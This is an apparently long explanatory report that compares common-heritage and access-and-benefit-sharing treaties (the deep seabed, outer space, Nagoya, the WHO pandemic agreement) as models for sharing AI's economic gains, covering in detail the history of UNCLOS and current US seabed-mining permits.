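# Common heritage and access-and-benefit-sharing regimes as models for sharing the gains from AI

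## What the sharing regimes are and why they are proposed as models for AI

International benefit-sharing regimes are treaties, and the bodies that run them, under which states agree to spread the gains from a resource beyond the country or company that exploits it. States have negotiated such regimes since the 1960s for outer space, the deep seabed, plants and microbes, and the pathogens that cause pandemics. Some researchers, officials and companies now look to them as models for AI benefit-sharing, the deliberate effort to spread the economic and social gains from AI across countries.

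Most of the regimes follow one of two designs or combine them. The older is the common heritage of mankind (recent documents often write "humankind"), a principle that the UN General Assembly declared for the seabed in 1970. It covers resources beyond national borders. Nobody may appropriate these resources, and a common body manages them and shares their benefits for everyone. The other is access and benefit-sharing, in which a user gets a resource on agreed conditions and gives the provider a share of the benefits from using it.

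### The two designs at work

Lumps of metal ore lie on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, in a zone legally called the Area. A company that wants to collect them needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority (the Authority), the Jamaica-based body that controls mining in the Area. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that the company sells $100 million of metal in a year and owes a royalty, a payment to the owner of a resource, of 5 percent. The Authority receives $5 million. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), it must first cover its own administrative expenses, then set money aside for developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from the new competition. It can share the rest through payments to member states or a fund for common purposes.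 A single body thus grants access and collects the royalty, and even landlocked countries that take no part in the mining have a claim on the proceeds.

Access and benefit-sharing is more like an ordinary commercial deal. Suppose a drug company wants a soil bacterium from a tropical country. It gets the government's permission and signs a contract to provide $20,000 for the samples, a year's training for two local chemists, and 1 percent of sales if a drug reaches the market. If the bacterium proves useless, the country keeps the $20,000 and the trained chemists but receives nothing more. If it leads to a drug with sales of $500 million a year, the country is owed $5 million a year, which it can collect only if it finds out that the drug came from its sample.

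A common heritage scheme needs a working institution before it can collect any money, and then a rule for dividing that money among states with very unequal populations and incomes. An access scheme can begin with a contract between two parties, but the money goes to whoever happened to hold the valuable sample, and each provider has to negotiate and enforce its own contracts. Both schemes work only if someone can refuse access. If a company can mine without a contract from the Authority, or get the bacterium from a laboratory freezer in another country, it has little reason to pay.

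### Four regimes and where they stand

The seabed regime is the fullest attempt at common heritage. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) governs the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the Area, has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) by RIFS, a sustainability institute in Potsdam. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Contractors (companies and agencies) may survey the seabed but may not mine it commercially, because member states have yet to agree on the Mining Code that would regulate extraction. RIFS reports that those talks will run into 2027.

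The United States never joined UNCLOS, and an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including beyond national jurisdiction, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for a permit on that basis and expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it gets the permit, commercial mining in the Area could begin outside the Authority's royalty system.

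The Outer Space Treaty is much less detailed. Article II bars national appropriation of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by any means, as quoted in several governments' objections in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*. The treaty has only general language on sharing, such as "the common interest of all mankind", a phrase highlighted in the treaty guide LegaCarta. It created no authority and set no royalty. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in December 1966. It entered into force in October 1967, according to *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020) from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) from COPUOS, the UN's space committee. Latvia and Malaysia joined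 later that year, bringing the total to 118.

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, applies access and benefit-sharing to genetic resources, which are plant, animal or microbial materials of actual or potential value that contain units of heredity, such as the bacterium in the example above. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* lists 143 parties, including China, India, Japan and the European Union but not the United States, Canada or Russia.

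The WHO's member states adopted the newest of the four, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. It includes a plan for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system, or PABS. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes the intended exchange, in which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for rapid and equitable access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The plan borrows from both designs, since a provider hands over a sample, as under Nagoya, but the benefits are meant to reach countries in general.

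Member states have not yet agreed on the terms of the exchange. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, found that in September 2026 negotiators were still working on which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, and how to set up an advisory group. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said there had been considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states now aim to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

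| Regime | Adopted | In force | Parties | State of sharing, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 19 December 1966 | 10 October 1967 | 118 | General promise, no payment system | UNOOSA; COPUOS; Dutch Treaty Database |
| UNCLOS, Part XI (deep seabed) | 1982 | 1994 | 171 states and the EU | No commercial mining, so no royalties | RIFS |
| Nagoya Protocol | 29 October 2010 | 12 October 2014 | 143 | Separate contracts between users and providers | Convention on Biological Diversity |
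| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | Not yet | None yet | PABS annex under negotiation | WHO |

### Monetary and non-monetary benefits

Monetary benefits are payments such as fees and royalties. Non-monetary benefits are everything else a provider or a poorer country might receive, such as training, data, technology, or finished products like vaccines. In the drug company's contract, the $20,000 and the 1 percent are monetary benefits, and the chemists' training is a non-monetary one.

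Non-monetary benefits can start early, since a contractor can train scientists and publish survey data years before it sells anything. They are also easy to inflate. The International Seabed Authority's list includes capacity-building and better scientific knowledge of the deep sea, both of which can be checked. But it also includes the orderly management of the international seabed, and even the existence of a legal regime that prevents unrestrained exploitation. The Authority adds that the category has no limit and cannot be quantified. An unregulated scramble for the seabed might well be worse for most countries, but under so broad a definition, every regime would count as sharing benefits. It seems safer to give weight to benefits that recipients would notice if they were missing, such as training places, usable datasets and delivered doses.

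### Adoption, entry into force and payment

Adopting a treaty settles its text but binds nobody, although news reports often treat adoption as the moment the sharing begins. A state may then sign to signal that it intends to join, but it takes on the obligations only when it ratifies the treaty, or accedes to it if it did not sign in time. Once enough states have ratified or acceded, the treaty enters into force, but only for those states.

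The Nagoya Protocol entered into force four years after it was adopted. *Nagoya Protocol Completes Required Number of Signatories to Enter into Force* (2014), a notice from the crop-biotechnology organisation ISAAA, reported 51 ratifications in August 2014, two months before the protocol took effect. Signatures were a poor guide to which countries would be bound by it. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's list, Australia and Thailand signed in 2012 but have still not ratified, while China never signed but acceded in 2016.

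Payment is a later stage and can take decades, because it requires detailed rules, someone to exploit the resource, and enough revenue to leave a surplus. UNCLOS has been in force for 32 years, but the Authority has not yet received any royalties. RIFS notes that the Authority has worked on its mining rules since 2000 and has finished them for exploration but not for extraction. The first royalties will go towards the Authority's running costs, which member states now fund, and towards the assistance fund for developing countries hurt by seabed mining, so governments hoping for a payment would still have to wait.

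The Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than ten months after its adoption, and most states have joined it, but it does not provide for any payments. Quick entry into force and wide membership are therefore poor evidence of sharing. With the Pandemic Agreement, states adopted the general text first and left the terms of the exchange to an annex, which secured a treaty in 2025 but postponed the hardest bargaining. States could adopt an AI benefit-sharing agreement in the same way, so it would be worth checking whether they had settled the terms of the exchange.

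### Why AI prompts the comparison

The argument for using these treaties as models begins with the concentration of AI development. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of work at the research organisation GovAI, places that development in a few high-income countries and China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise finds advanced systems and chips in a handful of countries. The firms that own the leading models collect the fees for using them, and most states have no such firm. These states are in a similar position to countries without mining ships in the 1970s or vaccine factories in 2020. Others hold the technology, and the best time to ask for a share is before the gains arrive.

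Clare and colleagues report calls for sharing from the UN's AI advisory body and two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts broad access to AI and equitable sharing of its benefits among four main functions of global AI governance. These bodies may have different aims. Clare and colleagues distinguish supporters who want faster growth in poorer countries from those who want countries to build their own AI. Others, mainly in the leading AI states, see sharing as a way to win allies and markets, and people now associated with the Trump administration have promoted access to American AI abroad for those reasons. A programme that suits this last group could leave recipients more dependent on the supplier.

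What countries would share is also open. Clare and colleagues set out three routes:

- Sharing resources means giving countries the computing power, data and training to develop AI themselves. It serves self-determination best, but it could spread dangerous capabilities and slow work at the frontier.
- Sharing access means making existing systems cheaper or easier to get, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries. This might be the most tractable route, though it needs safeguards against misuse.
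- Sharing financial proceeds means redistributing part of the money. Recipients could spend it as they liked, but somebody would have to persuade companies or governments to hand it over.

In the vocabulary of the older treaties, only the financial route is monetary.

A treaty to share the gains from AI would add little if markets spread AI on their own, and there is a reasonable case that they will. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. The download figures are good evidence of access to the models that developers choose to release. They are much weaker evidence about income, since a free download brings no revenue to the user's country, and they cannot show whether the strongest systems will stay open to everyone.

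Ownership is a harder problem for the comparison. The metals of the Area lay outside every border, and no company owned them when states declared them common heritage. An AI scheme would have to start with models that already belong to companies, which operate under the laws of particular states. Genetic resources may be a closer match, because states do control them and because a gene sequence, like a trained model, is information that people can copy. Proposals rarely work through such differences. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that governments and experts had offered many institutional analogies for AI but had seldom examined any of them in detail.

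Examining them means going through the choices that the designers of the older regimes had to make, and asking how each one turned out:

1. Who owns the resource, and so who may charge for it?
2. How can a scheme bring in the states whose companies hold the technology?
3. How much should users pay, and on what base?
4. How should states divide the money?
5. Is a general promise to share enough, without fixed payments?
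6. Should each provider make its own contract with each user?
7. How can anyone detect use without permission?
8. When does a common fund work better than separate contracts?
9. How can a scheme deliver goods such as vaccines, including when they are scarce?
10. Where would the money for a global AI fund come from?

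## Deciding who owns the resource

Nobody can charge for something that others are free to take, so a sharing scheme has to start from a legal claim to the resource. States have tried two kinds of claim, common ownership and national control. They declared that the minerals of the deep seabed belonged to everyone and created the International Seabed Authority to act on everyone's behalf. They began with a similar declaration for seeds, but it gave the supplying countries no way to ask for payment. Within ten years, states had replaced it with national control.

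### From Pardo's speech to the Law of the Sea Convention

The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records a speech on the seabed given on 1 November by Arvid Pardo, the first UN ambassador of newly independent Malta. Pardo argued that existing law encouraged states with the necessary technology to take the ocean floor for themselves, which would lead to a bigger scramble than the colonial one for Asia and Africa. The resource at stake was manganese nodules, which are potato-shaped lumps of ore. Pardo quoted estimates by John Mero, who had written a book on seabed minerals, that the Pacific's nodules held 6,000 years' supply of copper, compared with 40 years' supply in known reserves on land. Mero estimated that a ton of nodules would cost $28.50 to mine and process and would contain metals worth $40 to $100.

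An American congressman had already objected that there was no rush, and that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone could mine. He was right about the timing, since commercial mining has still not begun. Pardo's better argument was that governments should consider international control "before events take an irreversible course". Agreement is probably easier while no company has a mine to defend, but negotiators must then divide profits whose size they can only guess.

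In July 1967, before Pardo used the phrase "common heritage", a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges applied it to the high seas and proposed that their resources, apart from fish, should belong to the UN. Pardo instead wanted a separate agency to act as trustee for all countries. The practical reason, according to *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined* (Bird, 2025), was that the United States and the Soviet Union were unlikely to join a body in which small states had votes equal to theirs. Pardo's proposals also gave poor countries priority in receiving any revenue.

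Pardo deliberately chose the word "heritage" over "property". The ocean-policy writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese explains in an introduction to *The Common Heritage* (1975), a collection of Pardo's speeches, that property in Roman law includes the right to misuse a thing as well as to use it. Pardo wanted a right to use the seabed together with a duty to pass it on.

Delegates spent the next three years working out what this meant in law. Some tried to fit the seabed into Roman legal categories. A *res nullius*, such as a wild animal, belongs to nobody until someone catches it, while a *res communis* belongs to everybody and no one may take it over. Kiss (1985) points out in *The Common Heritage of Mankind* that the high seas combine the two, since no state can own the sea but fishers own their catch. Under the same rule, a mining company could not own the ocean floor but could keep every nodule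 it lifted. Bird finds this worry in the 1969 debates, when critics warned that banning territorial claims without an international regime would harm states unable to mine.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (Resolution 2749, 1970) made both the seabed and its resources common heritage. It also placed all exploitation under an international regime that states had yet to negotiate. The Assembly adopted the declaration by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

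A General Assembly declaration does not bind states in the way a treaty does. UNCLOS turned the principles into treaty obligations in 1982, mainly through three articles:

- Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind.
- Article 137 bars states and persons from appropriating any part of them. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts.
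- Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the financial and other economic benefits.

### The elements of common heritage

Most accounts of the principle contain the same five elements, although Mann Borgese (1978), in *Expanding the Common Heritage*, combines management and sharing into one:

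- No appropriation: being first to claim or occupy the resource confers no ownership.
- Common management: for the seabed, this is the Authority's job.
- Equitable sharing: poorer states receive special consideration.
- Peaceful use: nobody may use the area for military purposes, although delegates disagreed about how much military activity this ruled out.
- Care for future generations: present users must conserve the resource and its surroundings for people who come later.

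Legal support for these elements is uneven. The 1970 declaration calls for conservation of the seabed's natural resources but never mentions future generations. According to Friedman's *Activities in the Area for the benefit of "mankind as a whole"*, some delegates wanted UNCLOS to cover future generations, but the final text left them out.

Kiss nevertheless considers care for the future and peaceful use the core of the principle, and thinks the UNCLOS negotiators put too much weight on dividing money. On this view, common heritage is a form of trust and does not even require a ban on appropriation. Italy has sovereignty over Venice and Kenya over its elephants, but Kiss expects that the world would deny either state the right to destroy them. States might accept this version more readily because it doesn't change who owns the resource. It would do little for a country seeking revenue, because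 a duty to preserve Venice does not entitle anyone abroad to a share of its ticket sales.

### Who counts as mankind

UNCLOS does not define "mankind". Friedman, an Israeli scholar of the law of the sea, argues that the beneficiaries are states. Article 140 mentions states and peoples without full independence immediately after mankind, and the 1970 declaration refers to equitable sharing "by States". Most delegates who addressed the point in the negotiations also seem to have meant states. There is also a practical argument, since only states can vote in the Authority and nobody could collect a payment on behalf of people not yet born.

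Recent scholars tend to favour the wider reading, in which "mankind" means present and future people. They rely on the ordinary meaning of the word and on the idea of inheritance in "heritage". Documents of the Authority have also suggested that each individual may have an equal claim, and that benefit-sharing should consider future generations. The treaty gives this reading some support too, because Article 82 directs payments for minerals from the outer continental shelf to "States Parties", which shows that the drafters could name states when they meant only states. Friedman acknowledges this contrast but finds the evidence for the narrower reading stronger. That seems right as an account of what governments agreed to in 1982, but it does not settle what a new scheme should say.

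The disagreement affects where the money goes. If each state has an equal claim, Nauru, with around 12,000 people, should receive as much as India, with over 1.4 billion. If each person has an equal claim, India's share should be more than 100,000 times larger. If future generations also have a claim, that is a reason to save part of the revenue or leave some of the ore in the ground.

How "mankind" is read also affects whether the Authority may keep the money in a common fund. Its Finance Committee has suggested a fund that could pay for research and environmental protection, among other things. Friedman doubts that the Authority has the power to create it, because UNCLOS entitles states to the benefits and some of the spending would never reach them. An amendment or a decision of the member states might be necessary. But Article 140 allows sharing through "any appropriate mechanism", and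 states could agree to receive their benefits through a fund and still be the beneficiaries. The objection therefore seems less convincing than the reading of "mankind" it relies on.

The secretariat treats the Authority's member states as the beneficiaries, while Friedman would also include states that have not joined UNCLOS. On Friedman's reading, the United States could claim a share of the Authority's revenue even while licensing its own companies outside the system.

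In *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind* (1983), the German lawyer Rüdiger Wolfrum proposed a more limited basis for payment, treating the revenue as compensation to states unable to mine. This makes the payment a debt owed to those states and gives a reason to favour states without the technology over states that already profit from it. A country's claim would also weaken as its own mining industry grew. Future generations are hard to include in this account because compensation goes to states that are missing out now.

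### How genetic resources went the other way

Seeds, unlike nodules, come from within national territory. For much of the twentieth century, collectors nevertheless took samples from farmers' fields with little formality and stored them in gene banks, often abroad. In 1983 the member states of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote this practice into the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, a non-binding agreement that described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction.

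The Undertaking's wording resembled that of the seabed declaration, but its arrangement was almost the opposite. It created no authority that could refuse access and required no royalties from users. Anyone with a breeding programme could use the seeds, just as anyone with a trawler could fish the high seas.

Poor countries objected that foreign companies could gain exclusive rights to varieties bred from freely shared seed. Suppose a collector takes some disease-resistant wheat from a farmer's field and gives it to a gene bank. A foreign seed company gets a sample for free, crosses it with a commercial wheat for ten years, and registers the resulting variety. Under plant breeders' rights, established internationally by a 1961 convention, the company can then stop others from selling seed of that variety without permission. Farmers in the country that supplied the original wheat may have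 to pay for the improved seed. They could not have protected their own wheat this way, because a registered variety must be uniform and stable, and traditional varieties are usually too mixed to qualify.

Seed companies could reasonably reply that a farmer who gave away a handful of wheat still had the crop, and that breeding involved most of the cost and risk. Poor countries also gained from open exchange, since public research centres sent them improved varieties. But this does not explain why the farmers' contribution should be free to everyone while the law protected the breeders'.

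Developing countries first tried to remove the asymmetry by opening both sides. The Undertaking's definition of plant genetic resources included the lines that breeders were currently working on, so companies would have had to share their material too. Several industrial countries with seed industries refused to accept this. FAO's members then qualified the agreement in two rounds:

- In 1989 they agreed that plant breeders' rights were compatible with the Undertaking, and that free access did not have to mean free of charge. They also recognised "farmers' rights", based on the work of generations of farmers in conserving and improving crops.
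- In 1991 they made the heritage principle subject to states' sovereignty over their plant genetic resources. Breeders could withhold lines still under development. An international fund would put farmers' rights into effect, but the resolution did not oblige anyone to pay into it.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty covering animals and microbes as well as plants, completed the reversal in 1992. Article 15 gives national governments authority over access to genetic resources. That authority is the legal basis for access and benefit-sharing, since a user needs the provider country's informed consent. The preamble calls conservation "a common concern of humankind", which recognises a shared interest in biodiversity without making biodiversity shared property.

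Developing countries supported common heritage at sea and national sovereignty on land. The two positions were consistent as a bargaining strategy because each would let these countries set conditions for the companies that had the technology.

### What each claim does to bargaining and access

| | Common heritage of the seabed | National sovereignty over genetic resources |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains bargaining power | States without the technology, if they act together through a common body | States with material that users cannot get elsewhere |
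| Who can block | States with the technology, by staying out; members, by withholding agreement on the rules | Any provider government, by refusing a permit |
| Effect on access | Closed until the common body issues a contract | Conditional, with different terms in each country |
| Main weakness | States can shrink the common area or act outside it | Users can turn to another provider or to an existing copy |

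The common area began to shrink almost at once. The 1970 declaration left its precise limits "yet to be determined", and the most valuable known resources lay near the coasts. Pardo had suggested a boundary at a depth of 200 metres or 12 miles from shore, but by 1971 he was proposing 200 nautical miles as the line most governments would accept. Mann Borgese observes that the heritage could originally have included offshore oil worth billions of dollars, before coastal states claimed it. Jain (2025), in *Common Heritage of Mankind*, quotes Pardo describing the nodules that remained as "ugly little rocks lying in the darkest depths of all creation". States should therefore fix the boundary of a common resource when they declare it, because otherwise the most valuable parts may be claimed before sharing begins.

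Common heritage is also hard to enforce against a state that ignores it. Kiss explains that states mostly keep treaties because others can respond in kind, for instance by withdrawing a trade concession. That threat does not work here, since other countries would gain little by plundering the seabed in return. Protection depends on strong institutions, which states with the technology may refuse to join. Several of them declined to sign UNCLOS, and no major space power joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which applied the same principle.

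Under national sovereignty, countries that hold the same resource can undercut one another. If a useful plant grows in five countries, a company can approach whichever asks for the least. Often it does not need to approach any of them, because the Convention's benefit-sharing rules do not cover samples that left those countries before it took effect, and gene banks already held large collections by then. A country with a microbe found nowhere else is in a much stronger bargaining position than one with a widespread crop.

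Permits can also obstruct work that would never earn money. A botanist studying plant diseases may face the same application as a drug company, and the country may lose the research without gaining a payment. National ownership also does not guarantee that money reaches the farmers who kept a variety alive, since the government grants access and may keep the proceeds. Country-by-country bargaining works worst for food crops, because breeders combine material from many places and every country depends on crops that originated elsewhere. States therefore later made a separate treaty for crop seeds, with common terms for access.

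## Getting the states with the technology to join the seabed regime

The seabed had been declared common property, but the companies with the ships and engineers to mine it came from a small group of industrial countries. Without those countries, the regime would have had nothing to share. The terms offered in the 1982 text of UNCLOS failed to attract them. The 1994 Agreement brought in nearly all of them except the United States, which is now considering whether to license mining on its own.

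### The 1982 bargain

In the early 1970s developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, while industrial states wanted it to license any qualified company. In 1976 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed doing both. Under this "parallel system", companies would mine some sites and the Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the Authority, would mine others. UNCLOS set out how this would work:

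1. A company with a sponsoring state surveys an area big enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands its data to the Authority.
2. The Authority picks one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company gets a contract for the other part. It has a reason to divide the area fairly, because it does not know which part it will keep.
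3. Member states finance the Enterprise's first mine. They lend it half the money without interest and guarantee its borrowing for the rest.
4. If the Enterprise cannot buy suitable equipment on the open market, the company must sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. This duty lasts until the Enterprise has been producing for ten years.
5. The company pays $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of the contract. Once it is mining, it also owes a share of its production or profits.

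UNCLOS also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. For 25 years, seabed mines could produce no more nickel annually than the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If demand grew by 30,000 tonnes every year, for example, seabed mines could produce 168,000 tonnes of nickel in the first year, and the limit would rise by 18,000 tonnes each year after that.

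These terms could also change later. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference would reconsider the whole system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could change the rules for everyone.

### Why industrial states refused

The conference adopted UNCLOS in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained. In July President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign.

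The American complaint was partly commercial. A company would pay to survey two sites and then give one to the Enterprise, a competitor that would also have cheap government loans and a right to buy the company's technology. For up to ten years, the Enterprise would not owe the Authority the payments that its rivals made. Under the production ceiling, a company could find a good site, raise the money and still fail to get permission to produce. Critics of the technology rule had a weaker case on cost, since the Enterprise would have paid a commercial price and could use the rule only if it could not buy the technology on the open market. But a company could not refuse to sell, and American officials worried that this would set a precedent for other industries.

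The other complaint was about control. Developing countries had a large majority in the Assembly, where every member has one vote, and the review conference could bind the United States to amendments the Senate had never approved. Reagan also objected that national liberation movements might receive some of the revenue.

Developing countries ratified UNCLOS without the industrial states. The treaty needed 60 ratifications, and when the sixtieth came in November 1993, Iceland was almost the only Western country to have ratified. The treaty would take effect a year later, and its members would then have to run the Authority and finance the Enterprise without the largest economies, at a time when low metal prices had removed any commercial reason to mine. UN-sponsored talks on a compromise, under way since 1990, became urgent.

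### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The UN General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement that July, less than four months before UNCLOS took effect. The Agreement was formally meant to "implement" Part XI, but it prevails where the two texts conflict. Any state that has joined UNCLOS since then has accepted both.

| Part of the bargain | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Loans and guarantees from member states for a first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures |
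| Reserved sites | For the Enterprise or developing countries | Kept, but the company that gave up a site gets the first offer of a joint venture there, and can apply for the site if the Enterprise leaves it unused for at least 15 years |
| Technology | Compulsory sale on commercial terms | Open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask companies and sponsoring states to cooperate |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling; limits on subsidies instead |
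| Fees before mining | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year | $250,000 to apply; annual fee only once commercial production starts |
| Council votes | Majorities of two-thirds or three-quarters, or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus where possible; otherwise two-thirds, with a veto for each main interest group |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest | No review conference |

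The voting change gave industrial states the control they had lacked. The 36-member Council, which takes most of the Authority's important decisions, includes four of the largest consumers of the relevant metals and four of the largest investors in seabed mining. Three of the four members in either group can block a decision that goes to a vote. The developing countries on the Council have a similar veto as a bloc.

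The Agreement kept the common heritage principle and the ban on appropriation. Companies still need a sponsoring state and a contract, and they will still owe payments for equitable sharing. They must also still give up a site, though under later rules for some minerals they can instead offer the Authority a stake in a joint venture.

The drafters also made sure that the concessions would lapse if too few industrial states joined. The Agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had joined, including at least seven with early investments in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. It met that condition in 1996. Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. By July 2026, 155 of the Authority's 172 members had formally joined the Agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a record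 of the Authority's latest meetings.

The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. In July 2026, the Assembly elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

### Whether the concession saved the regime or emptied it

Defenders of the Agreement point out that Germany, France, Japan, China and Russia all hold or sponsor exploration contracts with the Authority, and that their dues help to pay for it. Without the Agreement, the Authority would have claimed to control the seabed on behalf of mankind while the main mining countries licensed one another's companies. The provisions that those countries refused to accept had also produced nothing, because a right to buy mining technology is worth little to an Enterprise that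 has no money.

Critics reply that sharing was supposed to mean more than a royalty. The Enterprise would have given poor countries a mining business of their own, with the skills and bargaining power that come from running one. It still does not operate, and for 2027 and 2028 together the Assembly approved $794,500 for it, compared with $29.9 million for the Authority's secretariat.

The reserved sites have also drifted from their purpose. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) holds a contract for reserved sites in the Pacific because Nauru, a developing country, sponsors it. But its parent is The Metals Company, the Canadian firm now seeking an American permit. NORI nevertheless describes itself as "turning Arvid Pardo's vision into a reality" in a submission quoted in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's order *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*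 (2026). Nauru may earn fees and royalties from the arrangement, but NORI is not a mining company owned by everyone.

The Agreement seems to have preserved the institution and the legal claim while giving up the plan for poor countries to become producers. That was probably the better choice in 1994, since the 1982 version was unlikely to bring in money or lead to mining. If the negotiators made a mistake, it was in the condition for entry into force, which required seven investor states to join but did not require the United States, whose objections had shaped the text, to be one of them. The United States could therefore get most of the changes it wanted and still stay out.

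### The American alternative

The United States had created its own legal route to seabed mining before UNCLOS was finished. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, issue American companies with exploration licences and then permits for commercial recovery. The Act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Congress intended the Act to apply until the United States joined an acceptable treaty. Congress also taxed future seabed production to create a fund to be shared internationally, but the tax expired in 1990 without raising anything because nobody was mining.

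NOAA issued licences to four consortia in 1984, but the Act was then largely unused for forty years. Companies needed it less once the 1994 Agreement offered them acceptable terms through the Authority. The Act came back into use because the Authority failed to finish its rules for mining.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

The 1994 Agreement includes a remedy in case members stall. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to complete the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules exist.

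In June 2021 Nauru used the rule on behalf of NORI, giving the Council a deadline of 9 July 2023, which it missed. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Council would then have to approve an application or could reject it after considering it. Nobody tested the point, because NORI did not apply. Council members said that commercial mining should not begin without regulations and set a new target of 2025, which they also missed.

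The rule put pressure on the Council's 36 member governments but could not make them agree. Under UNCLOS, the Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus, so a single member can hold them up. Such a deadline works only if it is clear what happens when it passes and the parties dislike that outcome enough to compromise. States that opposed mining could reasonably doubt that a company would invest billions of dollars based on a provisional approval that others would challenge.

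### The Metals Company's application

In March 2025, near the end of a Council session in Jamaica, delegates learned that The Metals Company would apply under the American law instead. On 24 April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 on seabed mining to reduce US dependence on rival countries for minerals.

The company applied for a licence and a permit through its American subsidiary, TMC USA. NOAA published the combined application that August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). The company expected a decision by mid-December, but none had been reported by 5 December 2026.

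Some headlines give the impression that mining permits already exist. Two events are easy to mistake for one:

- NOAA certified an exploration application from TMC USA. Certification means that the agency considers an applicant eligible, but the agency still has to issue the licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).
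- In November the administration awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals. These cover 31.5 million acres of US federal waters, for which a company bid $6 million, as Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported. The waters are not part of the Area, so the Authority has no say there.

Other companies have also applied. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that NOAA had found the company's Pacific application in "substantial compliance", an early stage of the process (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

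The American applications also threaten what remains of the parallel system because they overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise, an area nearly the size of Austria. The Enterprise's interim head, Eden Charles, told the Council in July that Pardo would have been appalled.

### The inquiry and the tribunal's orders

The Metals Company's subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) hold exploration contracts with the Authority, while another subsidiary, TMC USA, is seeking American permission for overlapping areas. Greenpeace argues that the contracts keep competitors off the sites, and that the company used data collected under them in its American application.

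In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were respecting the UNCLOS framework. The Authority wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all replied that they knew of no problem. Its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, picked two for further questions. The Commission asked NORI whether it was helping anyone to appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS, whether it was acting inconsistently with its exclusive rights, and whether it had shared its exploration data with outsiders.

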